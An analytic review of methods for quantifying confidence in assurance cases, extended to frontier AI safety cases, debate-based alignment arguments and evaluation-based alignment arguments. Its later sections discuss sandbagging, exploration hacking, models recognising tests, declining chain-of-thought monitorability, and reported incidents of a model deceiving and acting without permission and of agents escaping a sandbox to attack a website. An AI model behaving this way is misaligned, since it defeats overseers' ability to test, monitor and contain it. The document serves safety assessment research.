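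Some counterexamples don't depend on intuition. The 1999 manual of SERENE, a project on Bayesian networks for safety, has a pattern with separate nodes for how often failures occur and how severe they are. Graydon and Holloway describe two systems with the same four frequencies and the same four severities, paired differently. The worst failure has a frequency of one in a billion in the first system and one in a thousand in the second. Multiplying each frequency by its severity and adding the results gives an expected harm of about 1 for the first system (they print 10) and about a million for the second. The network gives identical results for both because it doesn't represent which severity belongs to which frequency.

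Supporters sometimes appeal to the mathematics instead. Nair and colleagues, who built one of the twelve techniques, point out that their underlying theory satisfies sensible rules. One such rule is that if every premise has the same grade of confidence, the conclusion gets that grade too. Graydon and Holloway reply that quite different formulas satisfy the same rules. For example, taking the weakest grade and taking the average grade both satisfy this one, but they give different results whenever the premises' grades differ.

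Graydon (2016) separately examined the count of eliminated doubts, which isn't one of the twelve techniques, in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*. Cohen had considered measuring support for a hypothesis by the number of tests it passes, but rejected the idea partly because one test can be much more searching than another. Graydon recommends renaming the count of eliminated doubts and telling regulators and developers that its validity still needs careful study.

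### An experiment with students and a survey of experts

Graydon and Holloway knew of only two empirical assessments of any of the twelve techniques. One was Cyra and Górski's experiment with 31 students in the last year of a Master's degree in information technology. The students attended a two-hour lecture on the method, and the researchers divided them into three groups, each working with a different kind of argument step. Each student received five simple arguments with the premises already rated, and rated the conclusions. Some questions appeared twice.

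Cyra and Górski measured how much students' answers changed when they were asked again, and how much the technique's output differed from the students' answers. They expressed both as a root-mean-square difference, a kind of average that gives large errors extra weight. The students' repeated answers differed by 0.62 to 1.03 steps on the rating scale, depending on the kind of argument and rating. The technique's output differed from the students' answers by 0.66 to 1.10 steps, so it matched a student's answer about as closely as the student did when asked again.

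This result is encouraging, but Cyra and Górski used the same answers to set the technique's scaling functions and to test them. The papers don't mention holding any answers back, so the fit may be worse on new arguments. The participants were also few and inexperienced.

A deeper limit is that the experiment compares the technique with unaided human judgement, which may itself be wrong. Cyra and Górski justify the technique by saying that people are bad at complex inference from uncertain sources. The comparison could still be sound if people judge single steps well enough and need help only with combining many steps, which is plausible. But the experiment tested only single steps, so it gives no evidence about how well the technique combines them.

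In the other assessment, Nair and colleagues presented their technique to 21 safety experts and surveyed them on whether it would make assessments of evidence more accurate. Four strongly agreed, nine agreed and eight neither agreed nor disagreed. Respondents in such surveys often give the answer they think the researchers want, and the papers describe no precaution against this. The experts also had no data on accuracy to go by.

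Graydon and Holloway's counterexample to the same technique suggests why a good impression isn't enough. The technique judges a hazard log by whether the person checking it is independent, the team's manager is identified, there are records of who attended the hazard workshops, and there is information about the staff's competence. Two engineers with a long history of incompetence could earn top marks on all four criteria, because records of their incompetence would count as information about competence.

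### What practitioners use

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. They had an average of 16 years' experience in assurance, and nine had worked on assurance cases for cars. All 19 had used review by colleagues or independent reviewers, 12 had used defeaters and nine had used checklists. Only two had applied a quantitative method to a real system.

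Thirteen participants viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively. The critics doubted that the methods give trustworthy results, that anyone can turn qualitative evidence into reliable inputs, and that they could defend a figure such as 86% to a regulator. One participant described two assessors on the same case: "you put totally different numbers, and then who do we trust?"

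However, 11 of the 13 critics knew of the methods but had never used them on a real system. Neither of the two interviewees who had done so was a critic; one was positive, and the researchers could not classify the other's opinion. The interviews are therefore good evidence of the methods' reputation and of why engineers avoid them, but poor evidence of how well they work.

Thirteen participants cited extra work as a barrier to assessing confidence by any method, and twelve cited poor guidance. Graydon and Holloway's review supports the complaint about extra work. Zhao and colleagues' network needs twelve nodes, nine probabilities and a table for every step of an argument, and Nair and colleagues' technique needs at least 51 diagram elements for every item of evidence.

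Only six participants had used a confidence assessment to help decide whether to deploy a system, although most of the twelve techniques are intended for this. Fourteen had used one to communicate with managers, customers and other stakeholders.

The participant who liked quantitative methods also gave the best testimony for defeaters. Their company had produced safety cases for earlier releases of a product, and the first time it also listed doubts, it found about 25 new problems, roughly 12 of them hard to fix. There was no comparison group, so another kind of fresh review might have found many of the same problems. Still, this is a more concrete benefit than either of the two earlier assessments recorded.

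Diemert and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional networks, and Diemert and Weber develop confidence methods themselves. Two analysts labelled the transcripts separately and agreed on an average of 57% of the detailed labels, and on 97% after discussing their differences. The counts above are therefore rough, and 19 volunteers can't represent every industry.

The interviews also don't show that the popular methods work. One participant thought engineers trust peer review too much, and nine worried about how to gain confidence in any confidence assessment, with or without numbers. Graydon and Holloway argue that if a number and a written judgement are equally unproven, the number is riskier because it looks more precise.

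### Three tests for a confidence method

Graydon and Holloway propose three ways to find out whether a technique measures confidence. The simplest is repeatability: different qualified people who apply the technique to the same argument should get similar results. The student experiment came closest to testing this for any of the twelve techniques, but it measured consistency by comparing each student's answers with that student's own earlier ones.

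Repeatability isn't enough, since a technique that always gave "medium" would be perfectly repeatable. Averaging has a milder form of the same defect. Suppose one assessor gives each of ten premises 0.95 and another gives each 0.90. Their averages differ by only 0.05, while their products are 0.60 and 0.35. The average looks more repeatable, but it also barely changes when the proof for one of 21 hazards fails. Researchers should therefore also test whether the result changes when they remove essential evidence.

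A technique should also give similar confidence figures for equivalent arguments, because two competent teams will write different arguments for the same system. The merged hazards example is a small test of this on paper, and the techniques of Yamamoto and of Ayoub and colleagues do badly on it with equal weights. A full trial would have several teams write cases for one system, which neither the student experiment nor the survey of experts did.

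The most demanding test is whether the figures predict outcomes, so that systems given higher confidence figures have fewer accidents and incidents. Graydon and Holloway note that accidents are rare and most safety arguments are confidential, so researchers would first have to compile a large historical record.

A rough calculation shows how large a study would need to be to test whether confidence figures predict accidents. Suppose one in 100 low-confidence systems has a serious accident over ten years, compared with one in 1,000 high-confidence systems. With 100 systems in each group, there would be a 33% chance of no accidents in either group. With 1,000 in each, researchers would expect about ten accidents in the low-confidence group and one in the high-confidence group, which is enough to see a difference.

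Even then, the comparison could mislead, because regulators reject some low-confidence systems and developers improve others before release. The systems left to study would mostly have high scores, so a useful technique could appear to predict nothing. Researchers could get results sooner by recording the probability assigned to each premise and checking later which premises were false. If the probabilities are accurate, about one in ten premises rated at 0.9 should be false.

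Two proposals from 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby's new rules and the three-valued method of Hafver and colleagues, still lack such evidence. For either one, researchers could start with the easiest of the three tests, which is to give one finished assurance case to ten assessors who are not allowed to talk to each other.

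## Assessing confidence in a safety case for a frontier AI model

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, have also become interested in safety cases. In November 2024, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues sketched the argument for one in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Their template treats each claim as simply true once the evidence has been gathered, and they suggested that assigning probabilities to the claims might make it more accurate. In February 2025, Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to the same argument in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*.

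### An argument from inability

The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template argues for this from inability, meaning that the model could not give attackers much help even if it had no safeguards. A control argument, by contrast, accepts that the model could do harm and relies on safeguards to prevent it. The inability argument runs as follows:

1. Divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones.
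2. For conventional attacks, choose risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the model helps a technical non-expert to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
3. Choose proxy tasks that stand in for the real attack. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of text hidden in a computer system.
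4. Test the model and show that it scores no higher than an apprentice.
5. Show that the test brought out everything the model can do. The evaluators must have tried hard enough, and the model must not have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

Developers can't test a model on attacks that nobody has imagined, so for novel attacks the template relies instead on monitoring after release, a protocol for revising the safety case, and an emergency protocol for taking the model offline. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that the claim about novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument to explain why the evidence supports it.

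Barrett and colleagues scored this part of the template, for which they had already written a hypothetical argument. Their figures therefore describe how fast a company would react to an attack, not confidence that the model is incapable of one.

### A seven-day plan for novel attacks

The claim in the scored fragment is that a company can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. The seven days include one for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for removing the model. A sideclaim is that each step starts as soon as the last one ends. In another branch, the claim that seven days is fast enough is based on the premise that no past novel attack caused losses above $1 billion in the week after its detection. That record doesn't include damage done before detection.

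Barrett and colleagues attach two defeaters to the fragment: that novel attacks have gone undetected for many weeks, and that executives might not follow the shutdown protocol because taking a model offline is expensive.

They think the doubt about detection is probably justified, and cite Stuxnet and Pegasus, two well-known examples of malware. To continue the exercise, they assume that monitoring would detect the attacks eventually and treat the doubt about speed as minor. But the subclaim is that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day, so eventual detection supports little of it.

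Assurance 2.0 also has a gap in how it treats the doubt about detection. It allows developers to accept a residual doubt only after assessing its risk, but they cannot estimate the harm from an attack nobody has imagined. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, which would limit the harm whatever form the attack took.

To help developers find further defeaters, they provide a checklist of 19 questions in four groups:

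- *Fallacious reasoning.* For example, does "uplift" mean the same thing at the top of the argument as at the bottom?
- *Uncertainty about the future.* Could attackers have AI tools that nobody has disclosed?
- *Completeness.* Do the assumptions of this safety case conflict with those of another?
- *Cognitive biases.* Did the evaluators choose proxy tasks so difficult that the model was bound to fail?

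They also want outsiders to search for defeaters, on the theory that the biases of critics and developers partly cancel out, as those of prosecution and defence do in court.

### Seven components at 99.3%

Seven components of the fragment need a probability: an item of evidence and a sideclaim for each of the three steps, plus the sideclaim about delays. Barrett and colleagues made up the probabilities to illustrate the arithmetic.

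| Subclaim | Evidence | Sideclaim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| The company revises the safety case within five days of detection | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The company takes the model offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

Multiplying the confidences in the three subclaims gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 = 0.218, or 21.8%. Including the sideclaim about delays, at 0.8, lowers this to 17.4%. The sum of doubts gives zero confidence with or without that sideclaim, because the doubts in the three subclaims (0.52, 0.19 and 0.44) already add up to 1.15.

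They then worked backwards from a target of 95% for the whole fragment. If all seven components have the same probability *p*, the product rule requires *p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* is 99.27%. The sum of doubts allows a total doubt of 0.05, or 0.0071 for each component, so *p* is 99.29%. The two rules nearly agree because they differ only by products of doubts, such as 0.0071 × 0.0071, which are tiny.

Seven components at 95% confidence each would give only 70% confidence overall. Diemert and Weber found that published arguments contain an average of 110 items of evidence. An argument of that size would need about 99.95% confidence in each item to reach 95% overall. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can justify such figures for claims about what executives will do in an emergency. They think it is more realistic for developers and regulators to aim for a detailed, shared understanding of the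 risks.

Bloomfield and Rushby returned to this example in 2025, when they withdrew the product as a general rule, and concluded that here it is exact. Each step depends on the one before, so the right rule is the conditional chain. The plain product gives the same result because the later subclaims already have their conditions built in. The deadline for revision, for example, runs from the moment of detection, so the 0.81 is already a conditional probability. (Bloomfield and Rushby write that the detection and removal subclaims have this form, but they must mean revision and removal.)

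The removal subclaim's deadline runs from the moment the top claim becomes false, which could be before anyone has noticed an attack. The chain works only if the deadline instead runs from the moment the revised safety case shows the problem.

Even then, the product is exact only for the claim that the company meets all three deadlines. It is a lower limit for the claim that matters, which is that the company finishes within seven days. A company that detects an attack in two days, revises its safety case in three and removes the model in one has missed the first deadline but finished in six days. If a third of the cases with a missed deadline still ended within the week, the probability of finishing in time would be 48% rather than 21.8%.

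### A panel of fifty language models

Real assessments need probabilities that somebody can defend. Barrett and colleagues tried the Delphi method, in which experts estimate a probability, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own. They lacked the time and contacts to recruit people, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and told each copy to answer as one of 40 kinds of specialist, such as a macroeconomist or a futurist.

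The panel answered each question in up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points. The copies of the model ran at a high "temperature", a setting that made their answers vary more. The final estimate was a weighted average that gave more weight to panellists whose answers changed least between rounds, so a panellist that kept repeating the same wrong answer would gain influence.

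As a validation test, the panel forecast the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The questions all dated from after 1 December 2023, and the model's training data ended in October 2023, so the model could not have learned the answers. Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, even though the human forecasts often drew on months of later news.

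Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge, though. Suppose 40 of the 100 events happened. A forecaster who answered 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling the events apart. Another who gave 90% to the 40 events that happened and 10% to the other 60 would be far more useful, but less well calibrated, because all of her 90% events happened and none of her 10% events did. The panel's estimates were less extreme than the human ones, which can improve calibration without any better insight into individual questions.

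Barrett and colleagues also report a "strong tendency" for the panel to be wrong more often when its answers were more spread out. The p-value was 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. If the pattern is real, an assessor could at least use the spread of answers to judge which estimates to distrust.

They then asked the panel how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to be sustained, and repeated the whole exercise ten times.

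| Defeater | Average estimate | Standard deviation over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' own data sets undermine the evaluation | 73% | 4 points |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% | 6 points |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% | 5 points |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% | 5 points |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a model down | 67% | 6 points |
| Evaluators under pressure choose convenient tasks | 66% | 4 points |
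| Evaluators cannot see all the ways others enhance a model | 62% | 7 points |
| The model schemes and gets past fine-tuning | 19% | 5 points |

If these figures are right, the template in its original form fails badly. The chance that none of the eight doubts is justified is at most 27%, one minus the largest estimate. If the doubts are independent, the chance is about 0.03%. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to remove most of the doubts with further work, and the template lists possible mitigations for several of them.

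The small standard deviations show that the procedure is reproducible. A regulator who ran the same script would get nearly the same answers, which is an advantage over two human assessors who disagree and can't say why. But the answers can still be wrong, because all 50 panellists are the same model with different instructions. They share its blind spots, so ten more runs would repeat the same errors.

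The validation also used Metaculus questions, which have a deadline and a definite answer. The statement "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed" has neither, so nobody can check whether 69% was a good estimate. The statement is also almost certainly true if it means that at least one attack somewhere stays secret.

Language models have improved greatly since GPT-4o-mini, so a current model might do better. Barrett and colleagues expect human experts to remain in the process for now, perhaps with models assisting them.

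### Which doubt to investigate first

Assurance 2.0 requires developers to resolve every defeater eventually, but the order affects how much work they waste. Barrett and colleagues put defeaters that threaten the soundness of the argument first. Next come those that would force the largest changes to the system or the argument, because such changes can make earlier work on smaller doubts irrelevant. For the rest, they calculate a score:

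score = (weight × probability + weight × impact) / (weight × effort)

Probability is the chance that the defeater will be sustained, and impact is how much refuting it would raise confidence in the top claim. Effort is a rough estimate of the work needed. Each has its own weight, set to 1 in the example.

Suppose that refuting the doubt about detection raises the evidence for that step from 0.6 to 0.85. Confidence in the fragment then rises from 17% to 25%. With a probability of 0.75 and an effort of 0.6, the score is (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38. The doubt about shutdown has a probability of 0.65, an impact of 0.03 and an effort of 0.8, which gives 0.85. The developers should therefore investigate detection first. (Without intermediate rounding, the impacts are 0.07 and 0.02, which doesn't change the order.)

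The ranking seems sensible here, but the score mostly measures probability, because impact makes up less than a tenth of the numerator for detection. The formula can also put a defeater that has no effect on confidence at the top of the list. With a probability of 0.9 and the same effort, such a defeater would score 1.5. Barrett and colleagues note that probability and impact are on different scales and recommend testing different weights.

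The other fault is that the weight on effort doesn't change the ranking, because it divides every score by the same number. A team with few staff therefore can't use it as Barrett and colleagues intended, to give effort more importance. Raising effort to a power would work. Squaring it, for example, penalises difficult investigations more heavily.

### How the inability premise expired

Barrett and colleagues thought an inability argument might be adequate for models in early 2025, but expected more capable models to need other arguments. Goemans and colleagues noted in 2024 that language models had not yet led to novel cyberattacks.

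In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability under the company's framework. It had rated earlier models one level lower, at "High". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on 1 September that the model did meet the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

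This is OpenAI's judgement of its own model, but OpenAI would also have to write the inability case, and it could hardly argue that Astra would fail to raise a technical non-expert to the level of an apprentice. The template's claim about conventional attacks covers the model without safeguards, so adding safeguards can't make it true.

The top claim may still be true. OpenAI released Astra two days later, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), these safeguards can stop a task they flag, and OpenAI warned that they may flag legitimate work. A safety case for Astra therefore has to be mainly a control argument, with premises about how reliably the safeguards work.

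The inability premise thus held for leading models for at most 22 months after the template was published in November 2024. It may have failed sooner, since some models at the High level could already have outperformed an apprentice. A test result for a specific 2024 model goes out of date more slowly, because that model doesn't change and becomes more dangerous only if people find better tools or prompts for it.

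### Later safety cases without a confidence figure

Two safety cases that researchers examined in 2026 contain no confidence assessment. One is Google DeepMind's 2025 argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this argument that used Assurance 2.0 and took about four person-months. DeepMind had not analysed how much confidence the claims needed or deserved.

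The case still had unresolved defeaters, so the reviewers did not calculate a figure either, although Bloomfield is one of the method's inventors. They weighed the evidence in words instead of numbers, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the items of evidence overlapped. They found "moderate confirmation" that the model lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacked such stealth in actual use. The two reviewers who did the weighing valued the exercise but found the results "not directly useful".

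*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) builds on DeepMind's argument and adds control measures. Its top claim includes a target of 1 in 10,000, but the case neither derives this number nor assesses confidence in it, a doubt that its own table of defeaters lists as open. The table also records that two of the inability claims depend on the same method of proxy evaluation rather than on independent evaluations.

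These two cases suggest that the probabilities Goemans and colleagues asked for in 2024 have not become a routine part of published safety cases, though developers may assess confidence privately.

### Whether a confidence figure could have given warning

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues asked how long DeepMind's case was meant to stay valid. Under DeepMind's rules, if a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular test will too. The reviewers object that the case relies on models lacking certain abilities, many of which developers are trying to build because they make products more useful. The same is probably true of cyber capabilities, since a model better at repairing code is likely to be better at finding flaws in it.

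The usual ways of quantifying confidence would not have shown how soon the cyber premise would fail. A count of eliminated doubts, a product of probabilities and a Bayesian network each describe one argument about one model, and none represents how fast the next model will improve. The checklist also omits the rate of progress in AI, though it covers attackers' evolving abilities.

Other methods would have helped somewhat. Gohar and colleagues want developers to record the assumptions behind each defeater, so that reviewers know to reassess it when the context changes. Reviewers would then know which changes to watch for, but not when to expect them. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* describes updates that lower confidence after a monitor reports violations, when the model is already in use.

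Estimating an inability argument's expiry date requires a forecast. Suppose three models released six months apart score 5%, 10% and 20% on a set of proxy tasks, and the danger threshold is 60%. An assessor could be 99% confident that the newest model is below the threshold. If scores keep doubling, a model will cross it in about ten months, but if they rise by 10 points per release, it will take two years. The range is wide, but either forecast gives a developer reason not to plan its next two years of releases around an inability argument.

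The template already recommends monitoring how performance grows with a model's size and computing power, but only as evidence against sudden jumps that could hide sandbagging. Barrett and colleagues also had a forecasting tool, a panel they had validated on questions with deadlines, but they used it to assess eight doubts that had no deadline. They could have asked the panel whether OpenAI would rate a model as Critical for cyber capability before October 2026, and anyone could now check the answer.

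## Comparing the premises of alignment approaches

When an inability argument no longer holds, developers can make a control argument or argue that the model is aligned, meaning that it will not cause serious harm even though it could. Researchers support alignment claims in very different ways, and an assessor comparing two of these arguments has to give them the same top claim. A suitable one is that an AI agent doing research inside the company that built it will not cause unacceptable harm by covertly working against its developers.

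### An agent that learns through debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine a company that uses such an agent for AI research. The agent works in an offline data centre for, say, 12 hours and does what would take a person one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the data centre. They focus mainly on the danger of sabotage, such as faked experimental data.

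The company wants to reward good research during training, but people may be unable to check the work of a system that is better at research than they are. Debate may help by having two AI players argue about an answer while a judge decides who wins. In the version Buhl and colleagues describe, a "prover" breaks its case for an answer into subclaims, an "estimator" assigns a probability to each, and the judge is another model that simulates human judgement. If honest play earns the most reward, training should make the agent honest, which in this argument means giving correct answers.

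The argument has four key claims, and all of them must hold:

1. Training has brought both players close to their best possible play, so that neither could gain much by playing differently.
2. Players that good give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training while the agent is in use keeps its error rate below a slightly higher limit.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

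The first claim faces a problem called exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a strategy that would earn a high reward, so training never reinforces that strategy. The developers would need evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards. Buhl and colleagues have several ideas for obtaining this evidence but no reliable method.

For many questions nobody knows the truth, so the developers cannot test the second claim by comparing the agent's answers with it. Buhl and colleagues instead compare debate with an imaginary procedure that examines every possible argument and counterargument. A real debate follows only one line of argument, but strong players should choose that line well. The comparison fails if a player can avoid losing with an *obfuscated* argument, whose flaw neither player can find with a realistic amount of computing. Buhl and colleagues hope the prover and estimator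 will avoid this problem, but their version works only if small errors in the estimator's probabilities leave the result unchanged, and they left the box for evidence on that point empty.

Buhl and colleagues would support the fourth claim partly by calculating how many bad actions to expect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, 1% of its actions are bad, and effective sabotage takes 30 bad actions. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of 30 or more in one run is about one in five million. But an agent that takes no bad actions in two runs out of three, and 30 in the third, also has an average error rate of 1%, and it could commit sabotage in a third of its runs. Buhl and colleagues want the calculation to use a probability distribution over the error rate, which would capture this clustering only if the distribution describes the rate in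 single runs, not the long-run average.

### A developer's argument from training and tests

OpenAI is collecting evidence of a more empirical kind. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, four outside organisations will evaluate the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring. One of them, Apollo Research, studies whether AI models deceive their developers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

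1. Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and attempts to provoke subversion do not bring it out.
3. The models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

These are claims for an assessor to check, and how they combine into an argument has to be reconstructed. The first gives a reason to think the model never acquired a tendency towards subversion. The second and third support the same conclusion from its behaviour, since nobody has seen any subversion. The fourth makes that observation informative, because not seeing subversion means little if it would leave no trace.

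Much of the fourth claim concerns the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. OpenAI calls a model "monitorable" to the extent that a monitor can reliably detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out.

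By late 2026, monitorability was falling. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the monitorability of frontier models in general was getting worse, and urged companies to avoid developments that would reduce it further. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the dismissals, which OpenAI attributes to mishandling of sensitive information, but they agree that monitorability needs to be preserved. In its reply, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*,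 OpenAI accepts that this will take an industry-wide commitment. The doubt about monitoring is therefore well founded, but an assessor would still have to find out how much subversion the monitors now miss.

One doubt about the second claim is that models may recognise tests. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI considers this serious enough to recommend that developers track it and set thresholds beyond which they would not go ahead. Good's measure of the weight of evidence can be used to calculate how much this could weaken the evidence from a test. Suppose an aligned model passes a test 99% of the time, while a subversive model passes only 5% of the time if it does not recognise the test, but always behaves well and passes if it does.

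| Share of tests that a subversive model recognises | Its chance of passing | Good's measure for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1.30 |
| Half | 52.5% | 0.28 |
| 80% | 81% | 0.09 |

At 80%, a pass is almost worthless as evidence, although an aligned model's results look exactly the same as before.

Tests can also miss behaviour simply because nobody thought to test for it. When OpenAI let some employees use a model built for long tasks, they saw failures that its existing pre-release tests had not covered. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

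Tests can still catch a misaligned model, unless it conceals every fault during them. In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed more deception than in GPT-6 Astra and a tendency to go ahead with tasks without permission. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes the company's head of safety systems on both points.

### The two lists of doubts

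The table shows both arguments and their main defeaters. For debate, it includes all twelve defeaters that Buhl and colleagues number in their text, plus exploration hacking and slow updates.

| Argument | Premise | Defeaters | Answers so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Training finds near-best play | It could take far too long; training could get stuck; the model could manipulate its own training; exploration hacking | An assumption that the agent is not capable enough to manipulate its training; little or no evidence on the rest |
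| Debate | Near-best play gives mostly correct answers | Some truths resist step-by-step argument; a word can change meaning between subclaims; judges have biases nobody knows about; good judgement in mathematics may not carry over; nobody knows how much bias is tolerable | Trial debates and better protocols, both still to come |
| Debate | The error rate stays low in use | Updates could come too slowly | Continued training |
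| Debate | A low error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm | The agent gains abilities in use; it misleads without saying anything false; staff ignore the protocol; runs coordinate despite the resets | Resets and, ideally, outside checks |
| Training and tests | Training gave no incentive for subversion | Faulty training tasks reward cheating | Reviews of the tasks |
| Training and tests | Tests do not bring out subversion | The model recognises tests; the tests miss new kinds of failure | Tracking of test recognition; new tests |
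| Training and tests | No attempts in internal use | Monitors missed an attempt; the failure is too rare to have occurred yet | Wider monitoring |
| Training and tests | Reasoning behind subversion is detectable | Reasoning becomes harder to monitor | Research on measuring and preserving monitorability |

The two arguments share an important doubt, although one relies on theory about a training game and the other on observation. Exploration hacking and test recognition are both ways for a model to behave differently when its behaviour affects its training or release. A model able to do one might well be able to do the other.

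Both arguments also depend on containment. Buhl and colleagues assume that unless the agent escapes, it can affect the world only through what leaves the data centre. They do not develop the branch of the argument about escape. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* concludes that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. The incident makes the undeveloped branch much more important, though it does not refute the debate argument, which assumes a data centre with no outside connection.

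If models' reasoning becomes harder to monitor, that mainly affects the argument from training and tests. The debate argument relies less on readable private reasoning because the judge rules on what the players argue openly.

### What the count and the probabilities add

On a strict count, Buhl and colleagues have eliminated none of their twelve numbered defeaters, which gives a score of 0|12. Accepting their assumption about the agent's abilities would raise it to 1|12. The score leaves out exploration hacking, which they call "a major gap", because they present it as a claim that needs support, not as a numbered defeater. For the argument from training and tests, the total number of defeaters would depend on who wrote the list.

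Even much better counts, such as 16|20 for one approach and 5|6 for the other, would not settle the comparison, because they would come from different lists of defeaters.

Before assigning probabilities, an assessor has to decide how the premises combine. The debate argument fails if any of its four key claims is false, so the conditional chain fits. Buhl and colleagues state each claim as true or false, but say that a real case should preferably use probabilities. In the argument from training and tests, a clean test record and a clean record in use support the same conclusion, so one could partly make up for the other, but both are weak evidence if subversion is undetectable.

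An invented example shows how much this difference in structure can matter. Approach A needs five independent premises, each with a probability of 0.92, so confidence in A is 0.92⁵ ≈ 0.66. Approach B needs only one of its two supports, each with a probability of 0.6. If the supports fail independently, confidence in B is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, and B ranks first. If they always fail together, it is 0.60, and A ranks first.

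Between these extremes, a small Bayesian network gives the confidence in B. Its one parent node is a shared cause that defeats both supports, with an arc to each. If the shared cause has probability *c*, each support must hold with probability 0.6 / (1 − *c*) when the cause is absent to keep its overall probability of 0.6. If the supports are otherwise independent, confidence in B is 1.2 − 0.36 / (1 − *c*).

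| Probability of the shared cause | Confidence in B | Confidence in A | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.66 | B |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.66 | B |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.66 | B |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.66 | B |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.66 | A |

The order reverses when *c* passes about 0.33. The individual probabilities stay the same, so an assessor who looked only at those would not notice the reversal.

The threshold also depends on whether the assessor had allowed for the shared cause when she estimated each support at 0.6. The calculation assumes she had. If she had not thought of it, her 0.6 applies only when the cause is absent, so confidence in B is 0.84 × (1 − *c*) and the order flips when *c* is about 0.22.

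For A to rank above B, the cause must also not defeat any of A's premises. If a cause with a probability of 0.33 would defeat one of them, that premise can have a probability of at most 0.67, not 0.92. With the other four still at 0.92 and independent, confidence in A is at most 0.48, and B ranks first again.

If the most likely shared cause is that reasoning has become unreadable, it weakens the argument from training and tests but leaves debate mostly unaffected. If it is that models behave differently when the outcome affects their training or release, it weakens both of these real arguments. An assessor therefore cannot rank the approaches without deciding which cause is more likely and how much each would weaken the arguments.

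If she assumes nothing about dependence, the range is 0.60 to 0.92 for A and 0.60 to 1 for B. These ranges overlap too much for her to rank the two.

The same network is a clearer guide to research priorities. With *c* at 0.3, confidence in B is 0.69. Improving one support until only the shared cause can defeat it raises this only to 0.70, while halving the probability of the shared cause alone raises it to 0.83. On these numbers, a team that has two good kinds of test would gain more from finding out whether its model recognises both than from refining them further.

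### Why pumps are easier

An engineer assessing an infusion pump can look up how often similar pumps had dangerous faults. There is no comparable record for the claim that a debate game has reached near-best play, because developers have not trained many agents through debate and then found out which were honest. Buhl and colleagues describe one step of their argument, that exploration hacking is the main way training can go wrong, as "mostly a hunch".

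Testing does not easily fill this gap. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, the safety researcher Joshua Clymer points out that a problem can be too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. Suppose a model turns against its users on one task in 100,000. A developer who runs 10,000 tests has a 90% chance of seeing no failures, but a million tasks in use would produce about ten.

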